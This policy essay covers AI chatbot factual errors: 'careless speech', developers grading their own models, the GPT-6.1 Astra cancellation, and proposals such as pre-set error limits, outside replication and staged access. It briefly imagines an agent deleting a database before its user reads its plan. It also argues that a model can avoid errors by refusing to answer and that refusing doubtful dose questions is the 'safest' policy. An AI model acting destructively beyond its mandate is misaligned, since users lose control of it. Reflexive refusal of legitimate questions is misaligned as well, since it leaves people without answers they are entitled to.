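Wachter and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, worry more about small mistakes than spectacular ones. They call the problem "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible output that contains subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or misleading references. Both experts and laypeople may believe it. They argue that because a few models now answer questions for a very large number of people, and each model spreads the same distortions to all its users, public knowledge becomes poorer and more uniform. As with pollution, the damage accumulates even though each contribution is too small for anyone to sue over.

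Errors are harder to correct when everyone shares them. Suppose 1,000 teachers are each wrong about 5% of facts, independently of one another. On any given fact, about 50 are wrong and the other 950 could correct them. If all the teachers instead rely on one model that has the same error rate and always gives the same answer, they are all wrong about the same 5% of facts. The average teacher makes as many mistakes as before, but no colleague can correct them.

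The same concentration makes some errors easier to repair. A company can often correct a mistake for every future user within a day, while nobody can retrain 1,000 teachers that quickly. A model's answers also vary, as Full Fact found when it asked the same questions every day. But the company first has to learn of the mistake, and a correction does not reach people who have already read the wrong answer or copied it into a report. Wachter and colleagues concede that the long-term harm is hard to measure, and they do not estimate its size. The harm is plausible, and the case for acting on it is stronger for subjects on which people have few other sources.

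Wachter and colleagues found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law as of 2024, only limited duties in areas such as science and education. They propose a new legal duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public when a subject is contentious. The duty concerns how a model's answers are justified, because they do not want any company or government to become the sole judge of truth. They answer the objection that this would restrict business by arguing that EU courts already allow restrictions in the public interest, such as a ban on advertising wine as easily digestible.

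The duty is more realistic than a demand for perfect accuracy because it would let developers release imperfect models. But it would be hard to enforce. A model can minimise false statements by refusing to answer, so a court would have to decide how many correct answers a developer must give up to avoid one error. Requiring a range of sources could also make answers worse when one source is right and the others are wrong.

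### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer usually chooses the tests, the baseline for comparison and the standard for release, then decides whether its own model has passed. It also profits from the release. People with a financial interest in a decision tend to resolve doubts in their own favour, so outsiders have reason to distrust the result even if everyone involved is honest.

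Developers have a large financial interest in releasing models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Former OpenAI employees have complained that commercial goals prevailed. Nolan quotes Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on long-term risks until 2024, as saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sources familiar with that team said it never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised.

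OpenAI can cite its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did the company some harm, as evidence of restraint. The news came the day before its annual developer conference, and Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, expected it to disappoint people already drawn away by Anthropic's prices. But the cancellation may also have helped the company. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, at a time of growing pressure for accountability. The cancellation shows that OpenAI is willing to stop a release in some circumstances, but not how it treats less serious faults that attract less attention.

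Several academics made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted to know how OpenAI had reached it, and called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to write enforceable rules.

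Developers can reply that they know their models better than any outsider, and that outside control has its own faults. For example, the US government reviewed the early customers of GPT-5.6 without publishing criteria beforehand that a rejected company could consult. This is a good reason to design oversight carefully, but it does not justify keeping the evidence private, since an outside laboratory can repeat a test without taking over the release decision.

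### Brakes that sometimes fail

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the GPT-6.1 decision. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, and asked why the standard should be different for an AI agent.

Any brake can fail, so the comparison with car brakes, taken literally, would rule out every car as well as every language model. Governments instead set standards for how well brakes must work, and manufacturers recall cars with dangerous defects. US carmakers certify that their own cars meet these standards, while European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The comparison therefore supports a fixed standard and some outside control, neither of which developers of general chatbots face for factual errors.

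Cars and chatbots also differ in what happens when they fail. If brakes failed 5% of the time, a driver who brakes 100 times a day would have about five failures a day. Nobody would drive that car, but many people reasonably use a chatbot with a 5% error rate, because most of its errors do little damage and, unlike a driver who needs to stop, they can check an answer before acting on it.

Baronchelli was talking about agents, and his comparison works much better for them because an agent can delete a database before its user has read what it intends to do. The comparison also fits a wrong dose given to someone who will take the medicine without asking anyone else, but not a wrong release date for a film. Even for agents, an observer judging the release would need to know how often the agent fails, and Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely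 GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, including seatbelts. This supports building safeguards, but it is a poor argument for releasing first and adding them later, because the United States did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T.

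### Rules that could improve the decision

Developers could meet some of these objections by committing to an error limit before they test a model, so that they couldn't choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. OpenAI already sets thresholds in advance for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so the idea is practical. The main drawback is that chance will sometimes produce the wrong decision. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if at most 20 of 1,000 checked answers contain an error. A model with a true error rate of 1.8% would fail about 27% of the time, and one with a rate of 2.2% would pass nearly 40% of the time. Checking 10,000 answers with the same 2% limit would reduce these risks to about 6% and 9%, but at 15 minutes per answer it would take 2,500 hours.

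An absolute limit on the error rate could supplement the usual comparison with the previous model and prevent small declines from adding up. Someone would have to justify the number, and a badly designed rule could keep a worse model in use. For example, a 2% limit that applied only to new models would block one with a 3% error rate even if the current model's rate were 5%. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the limit to the current model too, perhaps by restricting both models on the subjects where they fail. Users would then lose answers they now get, most of which are correct.

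Outside replication would address distrust of the developer more directly. An independent laboratory could test the model before launch on questions the developer has never seen, and publish the results along with the number of questions. If someone had done this for GPT-6 Astra, readers could have compared OpenAI's changing figures with a stable one. The developer would have to share an unreleased model securely and might have to delay its launch. The laboratory would need funding that does not depend on favourable results. Barez also worries that companies could capture such a system and shape regulation for their own benefit.

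More ambitiously, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) suggests that a neutral board oversee staged access. The board could require evidence about errors before a developer moved to the next group of users, and ensure that the early groups included ordinary people as well as experts. But early access is commercially valuable, so companies would lobby the board and might accuse it of favouritism. A board appointed by industry would lack the democratic approval that van de Poel asks for, while one appointed by a government could be slow or political. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a model that could do severe damage than for a routine update that slightly changes how often a chatbot gets dates wrong.

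Finally, developers could set different bars for different uses, much as society demands more evidence for a cancer drug than for a phone. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues offers one way to do this. If a wrong answer loses one point on a history question and 99 points on a question about doses, the model should answer the history question only when it is more than 50% confident and the dose question only when it is more than 99% confident. However, a general chatbot often has no way to determine how an answer will be used. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone writing a pub quiz. The safest policy is to apply the strict bar to all of them, though the quiz writer will then sometimes have to look up the answer elsewhere.
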